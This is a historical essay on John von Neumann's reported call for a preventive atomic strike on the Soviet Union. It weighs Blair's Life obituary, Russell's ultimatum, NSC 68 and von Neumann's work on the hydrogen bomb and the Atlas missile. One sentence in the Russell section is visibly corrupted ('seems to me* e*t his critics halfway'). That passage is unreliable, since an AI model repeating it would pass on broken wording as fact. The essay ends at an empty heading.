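# John von Neumann on preventive nuclear war, and how writers on AI use his record

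## The American nuclear monopoly and the debate over preventive war, 1945–1950

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born American mathematician who advised the United States government on weapons from the Second World War until his death. He helped found game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what other people choose. In 1945 he described a computer that keeps its program and data in one memory, a design most later computers follow. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, he helped design the explosive charges for the Nagasaki bomb. They squeezed a ball of plutonium from all sides until it detonated, a method called implosion. He also sat on the committee that picked the Japanese target cities in the spring of 1945. Officials therefore trusted him on both the physics of the bomb and its use. After he died, people who had known him reported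 that he had wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite him when they discuss what the leader in an AI race should do with its lead.

Other Americans discussed such an attack at the time and called it preventive war, meaning a war that a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger, when the rival is not about to attack. A preemptive strike is launched in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. An American raid on the unfinished Soviet plutonium works in 1947 would have been preventive, since the Soviet Union had no bomb yet, while a raid on Soviet bombers being loaded for an attack on New York would have been preemptive.

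Preemption differs from preventive war in what the attacker knows. The US Defense Department's definition of preemption, quoted in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Preventive war requires only the belief that war will come anyway and that waiting will make it worse. Real cases can be hard to classify. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study the Defense Department has released, objects that scholars who insist on the distinction have trouble drawing it, and that much of it rests on a moral preference for peace.

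### The monopoly and its expected end

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from the summer of 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most probable date for that test. Nobody well informed expected the monopoly to be permanent, and its approaching end gave some people a reason to hurry. The Soviet Union could not have answered an American attack in 1947 with atomic bombs, but ten years later it might have destroyed American cities in return. People who thought war was avoidable could let the advantage lapse, but to those who thought it certain, fighting early seemed likely to do the United States less damage.

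Military planners also doubted that any defence could stop a bomber force. In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, warned the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the Army officer and historian Gentile (2000) presents the speech as part of a wider pattern. He read the war plans and found that officers were still thinking about how to win, whereas the usual account has the United States moving quickly to deterrence, which means preventing an attack by being able to retaliate after it. The plans of 1946 to 1948, with code names such as Pincher, Broiler and Crankshaft, all opened with a fast atomic air offensive against Soviet industry.

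Such an offensive might not have won a war. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in the middle of 1948. In May 1949 the Harmon Report, prepared by a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated the effect of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will, and thought they might even unite the country behind its government. This finding weakens the case for an early war more than any moral objection does, because the case assumed that the monopoly was enough to win quickly.

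### Trading the bomb away

The United States could also have given up its monopoly in exchange for a promise that nobody else would build bombs. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed such a plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onward, and would inspect all countries for secret work. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

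The two governments disagreed over the order of these steps. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the United States still held bombs, during a transition whose length the United States would help decide. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the bomb first and destroying all existing ones within three months, then negotiating controls, with the veto intact. Soviet leaders also expected countries friendly to the United States to hold a majority in the new authority. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, which gave him little reason to accept any plan that would stop it. American officials objected to Gromyko's sequence because a ban without inspection would have disarmed only the country known to have bombs. The commission endorsed the American plan that December, with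 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later led campaigns against nuclear weapons, wanted to combine the offer with a threat. In October 1945, before the Baruch plan existed, he proposed that the United States lead a confederation with a monopoly of armed force and press the Soviet Union to join. He argued that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused after having time to reflect. Once the Baruch plan was proposed, he wanted the West to insist on that plan.

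Scholars still disagree about whether this was advocacy of preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions that the phrase can cover:

- The West ought to wage war on the Soviet Union, now or soon.
- The West ought to wage war unless the Soviets agree, under threat, to international controls, and they will probably agree.
- The West ought to wage war unless the Soviets agree, under threat, to international controls, and they will probably not agree.

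Perkins went through more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and found no call for unconditional war. Until the end of 1947, Russell expected the Soviet Union to agree rather than fight. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could give Russia the choice of joining or fighting, and added, "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce." His confidence fell after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the continued Soviet refusal of the Baruch plan. In March 1948 he offered no opinion on whether the Soviets would comply. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not think they would yield without war, and that war would be worthwhile even if Western Europe were lost to civilization for centuries.

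An answer Russell gave at Westminster School in London that November fixed his reputation. Asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he said that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy there were three possibilities: war before Russia had atomic bombs, war after, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear. Nigel Lawson, a future chancellor of the exchequer who was a pupil in the audience, remembered the answer decades later as a plain call for a nuclear attack.

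*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that Lawson kept the three possibilities but left out the "if". Earlier in the same talk, Russell had recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they could not win a war, which was the outcome he preferred. The article therefore rejects even Perkins's milder verdict. It compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect of the death penalty only to get a confession, and contrasts him with von Neumann, whose reported remark left the Soviet Union no condition to meet.

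Critics reply that Russell's condition made little difference. Douglas Lackey argued that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty hardly differs from a declaration of war. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have stayed socialist. Lawson argued that the condition was already met, because Russell expected the Russian policy to persist.

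Russell made his own defence harder by contradicting himself. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war, he said that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He then explained that he had meant putting pressure on Moscow to accept the Baruch plan, and added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

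That last admission seems to me*

e*t his critics halfway. His public offers gave Moscow a way to avoid war, so he did not call for one outright. But he accepted that the policy might end in war, and by the time of the Marseille letter he expected it to.

Two of Russell's contemporaries opposed threatening the Soviet Union. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed founding one without the Soviet Union and letting it join later. The American diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 for containment, which meant patiently resisting Soviet expansion, and warned that public threats could leave the Kremlin unable to back down without losing face. Russell's plan depended on the Kremlin backing down, and he never answered Kennan in print.

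### Preventive war in the armed services and in public

Some American officers favoured attacking first without an ultimatum. Major General Orvil Anderson, the main author of a US bombing survey report on the air war against Japan, argued in it that an enemy who builds a force for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first would count as defence. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests asked for a similar change in how the country defined aggression. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, because they considered the matter a political decision for the president. Gentile notes that they did not try to discredit the idea, but also that it never became official policy. Perkins goes too far in treating war plans such as Broiler as Pentagon advocacy of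 preventive war, since officers can plan how to fight a war without recommending that the country start one.

The argument reached the public in the summer of 1950, during the Korean War. On 25 August Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke at the Boston naval shipyard to a crowd that TIME put at 100,000. He asked Americans to become "aggressors for peace" and to be willing to do whatever peace required, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The Truman Library's *Matthews, Francis P. Papers* include letters responding to the speech. *What Are We Waiting For?*, a history of the controversy, takes its title from a marching song that one supporter sent him. It finds that many of his admirers had little idea how few bombs the country owned. Letters to a speaker are a poor measure of national opinion, though. In 1959 the strategist Bernard Brodie described the supporters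 of preventive war before 1950 as a very small but earnest minority.

Within days of Matthews's remarks, Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, told a newspaper reporter, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" (History News Network, *Quote of the Day*, 2006). He said he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. The American monopoly had ended a year earlier, so he was now proposing to destroy a small arsenal rather than to prevent one. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from the college. TIME reported that he next took command of a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics. Matthews kept his office until 1951 and then became ambassador to Ireland.

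### The official rejection

Both men contradicted a conclusion that government strategists had reached in secret that April. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy after the Soviet test, considered four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. It recommended the build-up. It called one of the arguments for war powerful, but gave reasons against going to war.

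The drafters' military argument resembled the Harmon Report's. An atomic attack would badly hurt the Soviet Union but probably not make it surrender, and Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, fought in Western Europe. The drafters also expected a surprise attack to be "morally corrosive" at home and to convince many people abroad, above all in Western Europe, that the war was unjust. After winning, the victors would struggle to build a stable order and would have made little progress in the ideological contest with communism.

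The National Security Council ruled out preventive war but left room for a preemptive strike if a Soviet attack was under way or about to begin. It also recorded that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce Moscow into agreements, which ruled out Russell's ultimatum. It had little hope for a deal on atomic disarmament, because disarmament would weaken the United States more than the Soviet Union, whose conventional forces would remain.

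Since *NSC 68* was secret, the public heard the rejection of preventive war from Truman. In a broadcast on 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech, he said, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war," and called such war the weapon of dictators (Truman Library, 1950). In his memoirs he added the practical objection that war prevents nothing except peace.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, also rejected preventive war after some hesitation. That September he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless and ruinous arms race might force the country to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. By August 1954 he was telling reporters that preventive war had become impossible. It would leave cities in ruins and many thousands dead, he said, and that was simply war. The national security policy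 he approved in January 1955 rejected preventive war and any act intended to provoke war.

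## What von Neumann is reported to have said, and the argument behind it

In October 1954, Eisenhower appointed von Neumann to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran American nuclear weapons production. Two months earlier, Eisenhower had told reporters that preventive war had become impossible. Many later writers say von Neumann had wanted such a war only a few years before his appointment. The remark they quote comes from one magazine article, published after his death.

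### The obituary in Life

Von Neumann died of cancer on 8 February 1957. On 25 February, Life magazine published a long obituary by the journalist Clay Blair, *Passing of a Great Mind*. Blair (1957) called von Neumann one of the few scientists to advocate preventive war and quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair reported that he went on to say that if you suggested five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock.

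The remark is plausible hearsay. Blair gave no source for it, though he credited other stories in the obituary to von Neumann's wife Klára, to physicists such as Hans Bethe, or at least to "a friend". He had clearly talked to people close to von Neumann, and the words "was remarking" suggest that von Neumann said it more than once. Blair also admired him and had no evident reason to invent a discreditable quotation. But von Neumann could no longer correct it, and Blair attributed to him a very similar line about the hydrogen bomb, that the question was not whether to build it but when to start calculating. Either von Neumann liked the formula or Blair tidied up what people told him.

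Blair also wrote that after the defeat of Germany and Japan, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. This does not quite fit Blair's other claim, because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb by 1950 and that reason no longer applied. Blair did not explain whether or how von Neumann's case had changed.

Later writers have repeated the remark in ways that make the evidence look stronger than it is. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of William Poundstone's 1992 book on von Neumann and game theory, dates the Life article to 1950, when von Neumann was alive and could have objected, but the article appeared after his death. The Guardian Weekly's *Number cruncher* describes him making the remark directly to Life, as if in an interview. Both also call the attack he wanted "pre-emptive", although Blair wrote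 "preventive" and mentioned no imminent Soviet attack.

The law professor Jules Lobel also quoted the remark, in an article that lists intellectuals who supported preventive war and cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's *History and Strategy*. Lobel's list includes the physicist Leo Szilard. Gene Dannen, who has studied Szilard for decades, rejects his inclusion and says that Trachtenberg misread his sources. One of them is a 1944 letter in which Szilard wrote that the world's uranium deposits would have to come under rigid control, "if necessary by force". He did not say that the force should be atomic or that its target should be the Soviet Union. Szilard's case does not clear von Neumann, because Blair is a separate source on him. But a claim can be cited many times on little evidence, and the later books and articles that quote von Neumann's remark add no new witness to it.

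### His letters and testimony

In 1951 von Neumann wrote to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission and later its chairman, that the Soviet-American conflict would probably end in a "total" collision. He concluded that the United States should arm as fast as it could. The letter is better evidence than the obituary because he wrote it himself, at the time. But a person could expect such a war and favor rapid arming, and still oppose striking first.

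Von Neumann testified on 27 April 1954 at the hearing on whether the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos, should keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints much of the testimony. A lawyer asked whether Oppenheimer had thought it immoral to develop the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann said he assumed so, and added, "My view on that is quite hard boiled, and that was known." He described the Second World War as a triangular war in which two of America's enemies, Germany and the Soviet Union, had happened to fight each other. The chairman then asked whether at Los Alamos he would have treated an approach on behalf of Soviet spies differently from one on behalf of the British. Von Neumann said yes, because war with Russia within ten years had been likely and war with England unlikely.

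So von Neumann regarded the Soviet Union as a future enemy while it was still an ally. Nobody at the hearing asked him about attacking it, and he didn't raise the subject.

In March 1955 von Neumann told the senators considering his appointment to the Atomic Energy Commission that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people. The Senate group approved him unanimously and discussed his support of Oppenheimer, according to the headline of The New York Times' *DR. VON NEUMANN BACKED FOR A.E.C* (1955).

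Von Neumann's anti-communism began in Hungary. He was fifteen, the son of a banker, when the Communist Béla Kun held power in Budapest for a few months in 1919. The historian Robert Leonard points out in *New Light on von Neumann* (2009) that most assimilated Jewish families like his opposed Kun. Many Hungarians nevertheless blamed Jews for the revolution because most of its commissars were Jewish. Admiral Horthy's regime, which followed, carried out a campaign of terror and in 1920 passed a law limiting the number of Jews at universities. Von Neumann therefore had early reason to fear the nationalist right as well as the communists.

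The Nazis seem to have affected him more deeply than either. In a letter to Klára in 1949 he wrote of "my total disillusionment in human decency between 1933 and September 1938", which he blamed on both Nazism and the rest of humanity's reaction to it. September 1938 was the month of the Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He may well have wanted to stop Stalin before the democracies could repeat that mistake, but the letter is about why he disliked returning to Europe and does not mention the Soviet Union.

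Leonard also quotes letters from the 1930s in which von Neumann predicted a European war. In March 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, he told the physicist Rudolf Ortvay that the catastrophe could not be avoided, and that anyone who disagreed would have to show why it would not happen. He was right, which may have made him more confident when he made the same kind of forecast about the Soviet Union.

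The biographies are further removed from the events. According to Leonard, Steve Heims's 1980 biography was critical of von Neumann as a Cold War hawk, while Norman Macrae's, from 1992, celebrated his anti-communism. The biographers' opinions of him are not evidence of what he recommended, or to whom.

None of this material shows von Neumann advising a president, a general or a government committee to attack. Blair wrote that von Neumann "urged" the use of atomic weapons but did not say whom he urged. There is also no retraction. Some writers say that he later came to support deterrence, and he did work on missiles that could serve it. But a person who had wanted to strike in 1946 could support deterrence in 1955 because it was no longer possible to strike without heavy American losses. The evidence is good that he expected war and wanted to arm for it. The evidence that he wanted to start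 it is weaker but hard to dismiss.

### The argument Blair reported

Blair insisted that von Neumann's position was no emotional crusade. He attributed to him a chain of reasoning that runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has become too small for nations to conduct their affairs independently of one another.
2. World government is therefore inevitable, and the sooner it comes the better.
3. Nobody can establish it while Soviet communism dominates half the globe.
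4. War with the Soviet Union is a matter of when, not whether.
5. The United States should therefore attack now, while it is far ahead.

Many opponents of an attack, including Einstein, also wanted a world government. Bertrand Russell's view was closer to von Neumann's. Russell (1948) wrote to Walter Marseille that "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established", but in public he still attached a condition that Moscow could meet.

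The fourth step does not follow from the first three. If world government is inevitable and Soviet power blocks it, then Soviet power must end, but it could end through internal collapse, reform or a negotiated settlement. Von Neumann needed a separate reason to think that war was certain, and Blair gave only von Neumann's slogan, "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when."

The last step needs two more assumptions. One is that an early war would be less destructive than a late one, which was reasonable as long as the Soviet arsenal was growing. The other is that an early war would prevent later ones.

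### When would striking have paid?

A simple inequality, offered here as an illustration and not as anything von Neumann wrote, shows how much the conclusion depends on those assumptions. Let *C* be the cost of striking now, *p* the chance of a later war if nobody strikes, *q* the chance that the strike prevents that war, and *L* the loss if the war comes. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Striking costs *C* for certain and leaves a remaining risk of *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Striking is the cheaper choice only if

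*C* < *q* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose two people agree that *C* is 10 and that *L*, the harm from a later war, is 100. The first is sure that war is coming (*p* = 1) and thinks a strike would very probably prevent it (*q* = 0.9), so they compare 10 with an expected benefit of 90, and strike. The second puts the chance of war at 0.2 and the chance of success at 0.4, so they compare 10 with 8, and wait.

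At the time, the cost *C* was probably much higher than 10, because the American stockpile was too small to make a quick surrender likely. If the strike itself set off a long war in Europe, as *NSC 68* predicted, *C* might be 60. Even a person who put the chance of war at 0.9 and the chance of success at 0.6 would then compare 60 with 54 and decide to wait.

Von Neumann recalled at the hearing that in December 1949 Oppenheimer had argued that the United States could probably already "saturate" the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, hitting every worthwhile target, while the Soviet Union could not yet do the same in return. This supports the idea that the American advantage was temporary. But the Harmon Report had given little hope that such an attack would make the Soviet government surrender.

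The value of *q* also depended on what the Soviet Union did after the attack. Bombing could have killed scientists and wrecked factories, delaying the Soviet bomb by years. Supporters of an early strike can add that the American arsenal would have kept growing in the meantime, making a second attack more powerful than the first. But the survivors would have had a much stronger motive to build a bomb, and they could have scattered the work and moved it underground. American intelligence had expected the first Soviet test about four years later than it happened, so it probably could not have found every hidden plant. To keep the Soviet Union disarmed for good, the United States would probably have had to occupy it or bomb it again every few years.

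Many people shared von Neumann's forecast of war. *The Great Dilemma* (1957), a typescript from the summer after his death, compared the two powers to Athens and Sparta and said that people had come to regard war between them as more and more probable. Others warned in the 1940s that this belief was dangerous, because a public that thinks war inevitable stops trying to avoid it. The inequality leaves that out, since it treats *p* as something American policy cannot change. In practice, the United States tried to lower *p* by deterring an attack.

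The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having fought the war von Neumann expected. One outcome cannot establish what the odds were, but this one is evidence against the higher estimates. Peace had a probability of 0.1 if the chance of war was 0.9, and 0.8 if the chance of war was 0.2, so the peaceful ending is eight times as likely on the lower estimate. It also rules out the claim that war was certain. If the United States had struck, nobody could have made this comparison. The Defense Department study *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed.

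Waiting also gives people time to learn, a benefit that "why not today?" leaves out. Suppose that a strike would do 10 units of harm this year and 12 next year, that it is certain to work, and that no war will come in the meantime. If there is a chance *r* of discovering during the year that war is avoidable, waiting has an expected harm of 12 × (1 − *r*), which is less than 10 whenever *r* is above one in six. Only someone almost certain that war is unavoidable should care whether the strike comes at one o'clock or five o'clock.

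Von Neumann was exceptionally fast at this arithmetic, but that gave him no special knowledge of Soviet intentions. A New Republic review of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of him warns that the many anecdotes about his brilliance can lead readers to assume he was equally right about the Cold War.

### The moral objection

Even if the numbers favour an attack, the inequality leaves out who would die and what they had done. An atomic attack on Soviet cities would have killed people who had no say in Soviet policy, to prevent a war that their government had not started and might never start. Many people think it wrong to kill innocent people to achieve a better total, even if a loss of 10 would prevent a loss of 90.

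Von Neumann's defenders can reply that he did not know how the Cold War would end. If he believed that a far worse war was certain, he also believed that waiting would kill more people, Soviet civilians among them. It is unfair to judge him by an outcome that also surprised many of his contemporaries.

This reply excuses him for a wrong forecast, but it does not justify acting on it. He could have known that he was uncertain, and an attack would have been irreversible. He also had evidence that his sense of timing was poor. He told the Oppenheimer hearing that during the war he had seen a high probability of fighting Russia within ten years, and those ten years were more or less over when he testified.

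He thought the bomb had affected ordinary morality. At the same hearing, while defending Oppenheimer's security lapses, he said that he and his colleagues had suddenly been dealing with something that could "blow up the world" and had had to work out a code of conduct as they went along. If Blair's report is accurate, von Neumann's own code allowed a surprise attack on a country at peace with the United States.

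### Game theory or politics?

Because von Neumann helped found game theory, people often assume it led him to advocate preventive war. The Guardian Weekly described his call for an attack as an application of the theory. Heims made a subtler connection. He thought the theory portrayed people as ruthlessly pursuing their own interests, and that this view suited a man who preferred to err on the side of suspicion.

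Von Neumann's first major result in game theory, from 1928, concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He proved that each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, however clever the opponent is, and that neither can guarantee more. The best strategy may involve choosing at random. In stone-paper-scissors, which he discussed in a popular talk at Princeton in the 1930s, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time cannot lose on average. A player who reasons this way prepares for the worst the opponent could do.

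Both sides can lose a nuclear war, so it is not a zero-sum game. The prisoner's dilemma fits it better, and American Heritage's reviewer used it to explain how von Neumann and Russell could both have been so wrong. The version below uses invented numbers, and each cell gives the American payoff first and the Soviet payoff second.

| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union attacks |
|---|---|---|
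| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. But this conclusion depends on the numbers in the table. If the victim can retaliate, so that attacking alone is worth 2 instead of 4, then holding back becomes the best response to an opponent who holds back. Deciding which table describes the United States and the Soviet Union in 1950 takes a judgement about weapons and about what the Soviet leaders wanted, which game theory alone cannot provide.

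The dates also count against the idea that the prisoner's dilemma persuaded him. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, devised the game in 1950, but by Blair's account von Neumann had been urging an attack since soon after the Second World War. The argument Blair reported is hardly game theory, since it assumes that war is inevitable and gives the Soviet Union no choices to make.

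Leonard reverses the usual story, arguing that von Neumann's politics helped to produce his game theory. Von Neumann dropped the subject after 1928 and returned to it about ten years later, when the Nazis were destroying the academic world he had grown up in and Hungary was passing laws against its Jews. He then extended the theory from parlour games to society in the book he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Leonard suggests that the work may even have been therapeutic. Leonard also quotes Klára, who wrote that her husband had an "almost primitive lack of ability to handle his emotions". That is hard to reconcile with Blair's picture of a man who came to favour war through cold reasoning.

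Leonard has the better case on the order of events, because von Neumann was predicting catastrophe in his letters before he took up game theory again. Heims's suggestion that the theory then reinforced von Neumann's habits of mind could still be right. But nobody has produced a calculation in which von Neumann used game theory to derive the case for preventive war, and his pessimism had other sources. He read the ancient Greek historians in the original, and his close friend Stanisław Ulam suspected that they had shaped his expectations about political events.

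## From the hydrogen bomb to the intercontinental missile, 1949–1957

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 started an argument in Washington over whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. Von Neumann wanted it built quickly. His part in that argument and in the later missile programme is much better documented than the remark about bombing "today", because he testified about the argument and chaired the official committee behind the programme.

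### The quarrel with Oppenheimer, and the testimony for him

In October 1949 the scientists on the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer also signed an annex that said "We believe a super bomb should never be produced". According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded at his hearing that the annex opposed the programme itself as well as its speed.

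Oppenheimer by then directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann was a professor. They discussed the bomb at least twice that December, for about half an hour each time. According to von Neumann's testimony in Polenberg, Oppenheimer thought a crash programme would disrupt work on fission bombs for the sake of a weapon that might fail. He doubted that a bigger explosion would be proportionally more useful. He expected the Soviet Union to follow, and thought the United States was probably the more vulnerable country. He also saw a second and possibly last chance to negotiate control and disarmament.

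None of this persuaded von Neumann, who wanted "a very accelerated program". Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. Oppenheimer was right that the Russians would follow, but Soviet physicists had begun work on a thermonuclear weapon before Truman made his decision, so American restraint might not have stopped them.

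When the government questioned Oppenheimer's loyalty in 1954, von Neumann testified for him. He said he had no doubt of Oppenheimer's loyalty or integrity, and that Oppenheimer had accepted Truman's decision with good grace. His best evidence was a meeting Oppenheimer called in Princeton in June 1951 to settle technical changes to the programme. Von Neumann said that anyone who wanted to misdirect the work by subtle means could have done so there, but that Oppenheimer had been constructive.

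The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, pressed von Neumann on a wartime incident. Haakon Chevalier, a friend of Oppenheimer's, had told him of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he delayed reporting it and then lied to security officers. Von Neumann replied that secret work had been new to them all, and that he would judge the lapse as he would a friend's adolescent escapade. Robb asked if honesty depended on the international situation. Von Neumann answered that it depended on strain, since "practically everybody will lie under anesthesia."

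Gainor (2011) writes in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* that von Neumann refused to take part in the Oppenheimer security case, but the hearing transcript contradicts this. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified against Oppenheimer and lost many friends over it. In an interview for Web of Stories, he named von Neumann among the friends who stayed. Von Neumann was hostile to the Soviet Union, but he evidently did not treat Americans who wanted a softer policy as disloyal.

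The commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance anyway. Eugene Zuckert, one of the commissioners who voted against him, left that June. In December, Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) reported that von Neumann would replace Zuckert.

### Why a bigger bomb made a smaller rocket possible

The 1952 device weighed eighty-two tons, too much for any aircraft to carry. In March 1953 von Neumann and Teller told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a hydrogen bomb could weigh less than a ton and explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, or one megaton. Bernard Schriever, a colonel who had come to discuss a new bomber, saw that such a bomb could arm an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The Air Force was already developing an ICBM called Atlas, but slowly. The predicted bomb would have about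 fifty times the yield of the fission warhead planned for Atlas.

Fifty times the yield does not destroy things fifty times as far away. A blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows roughly as the cube root of the yield:

radius ratio ≈ (yield ratio)^(1/3) = 50^(1/3) ≈ 3.7

The area destroyed grows as the square of the radius, so it increases about fourteen times. Oppenheimer had therefore been right that a bigger bomb is an inefficient way to destroy a larger area, at least for a bomber crew that can see its target. But a missile of the 1950s might miss by miles, so it needed a bomb with a wide radius of destruction, even an inefficient one.

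The lower weight mattered as much, because a lighter warhead needs less fuel and therefore a smaller rocket with fewer engines. Schriever later told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Atlas as flown weighed about a quarter of that and had three engines.

### The Teapot Committee

Schriever went to Princeton in May 1953 to check the warhead prediction with von Neumann. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's special assistant for research and development, made the same trip twelve days later. Gardner had run an electronics company and already wanted a faster missile programme. Neufeld (1990), in an official Air Force history, quotes a description of him as "sharp, abrupt, irascible, cold, unpleasant". A Scientific Advisory Board panel led by von Neumann confirmed the prediction that October.

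The same month Gardner set up the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, code-named the Teapot Committee, with von Neumann as chairman. The Air Staff, the service's headquarters in Washington, had wanted the Scientific Advisory Board to do the review instead. Gardner chose eleven members:

- from universities, von Neumann, Clark Millikan, Charles Lauritsen and Louis Dunn of Caltech, George Kistiakowsky of Harvard and Jerome Wiesner of MIT;
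- from industry, Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs, Lawrence Hyland of Bendix, Allen Puckett of Hughes Aircraft, and Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, who had just left Hughes to found their own company.

Gardner hoped that such people could win over sceptical officers. But Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, says that Gardner stacked the committee with people who already favoured the missile. Ramo and Wooldridge's company also had the contract to support the committee's work, and later won the job of technical direction for the missile programme. The committee's enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence than its members' reputations suggest, though later tests and flights bore out its technical forecast.

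Gardner asked the committee what the hydrogen bomb meant for long-range missiles, and whether the Soviet Union might be ahead. The members divided the Air Force's three projects among themselves. Millikan's group studied Snark, a pilotless jet that flew below the speed of sound, and Hyland's studied Navaho, a faster winged missile launched by a rocket booster. Von Neumann's group studied Atlas. Hyland remembered that after the other two groups had reported, von Neumann summed up in a "masterly fashion" and persuaded the committee that Atlas was the best prospect.

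The report went to Gardner on 10 February 1954. It recommended simplifying Snark and continuing Navaho mainly for its rocket engine, which an ICBM could use. The committee thought Atlas could be ready in six to eight years, but only after a "radical reorganization". It praised the work of Convair, the aircraft company that had been developing Atlas, but wanted a new agency above the company to direct the whole programme.

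The requirements for Atlas changed greatly between 1951 and 1954. The 1951 figures below are from Neufeld, and the 1954 figures are from Gainor. Accuracy is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the missiles should land.

| | Air Force requirement, 1951 | Teapot Committee, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead weight | 8,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds |
| Accuracy | 1,500 feet | 2 to 3 nautical miles (about 12,000 to 18,000 feet) |

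The committee loosened the accuracy requirement by a factor of eight to twelve. Under the cube-root rule, the larger bomb justified loosening it by a factor of only 3.7, to about 5,500 feet, so the bomb's size cannot be the whole explanation. The old requirement was probably stricter than necessary for a target as big as a city, and a one-megaton explosion wrecks ordinary houses out to about four miles.

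The committee had little evidence about the Soviet missile effort. The first draft reflected von Neumann's strong views and described that effort in more alarming terms. His colleagues insisted on softening it to state that intelligence did not allow a positive estimate but that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out." Von Neumann then added a personal statement of his "grave concern." The Soviet government approved its own ICBM only that May, so it probably had no large lead. Von Neumann's alarm went beyond the evidence, but it was partly justified in August 1957, when the Soviet R-7 missile flew successfully four months before Atlas did.

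A second study, by the physicist Bruno Augenstein of the RAND Corporation, had appeared two days before the committee's. It too proposed a 1,500-pound warhead and a looser accuracy requirement, and it forecast a useful missile before 1960, five years earlier than the existing plan. Augenstein had briefed the committee on his results in December, so the two studies were not fully independent, although the National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program* presents RAND and the committee as independent organisations that reached the same conclusion. Augenstein also discussed scattering and hardening the launch sites so that some missiles would survive a Soviet first strike, which deterrence requires.

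### From the report to the first missiles

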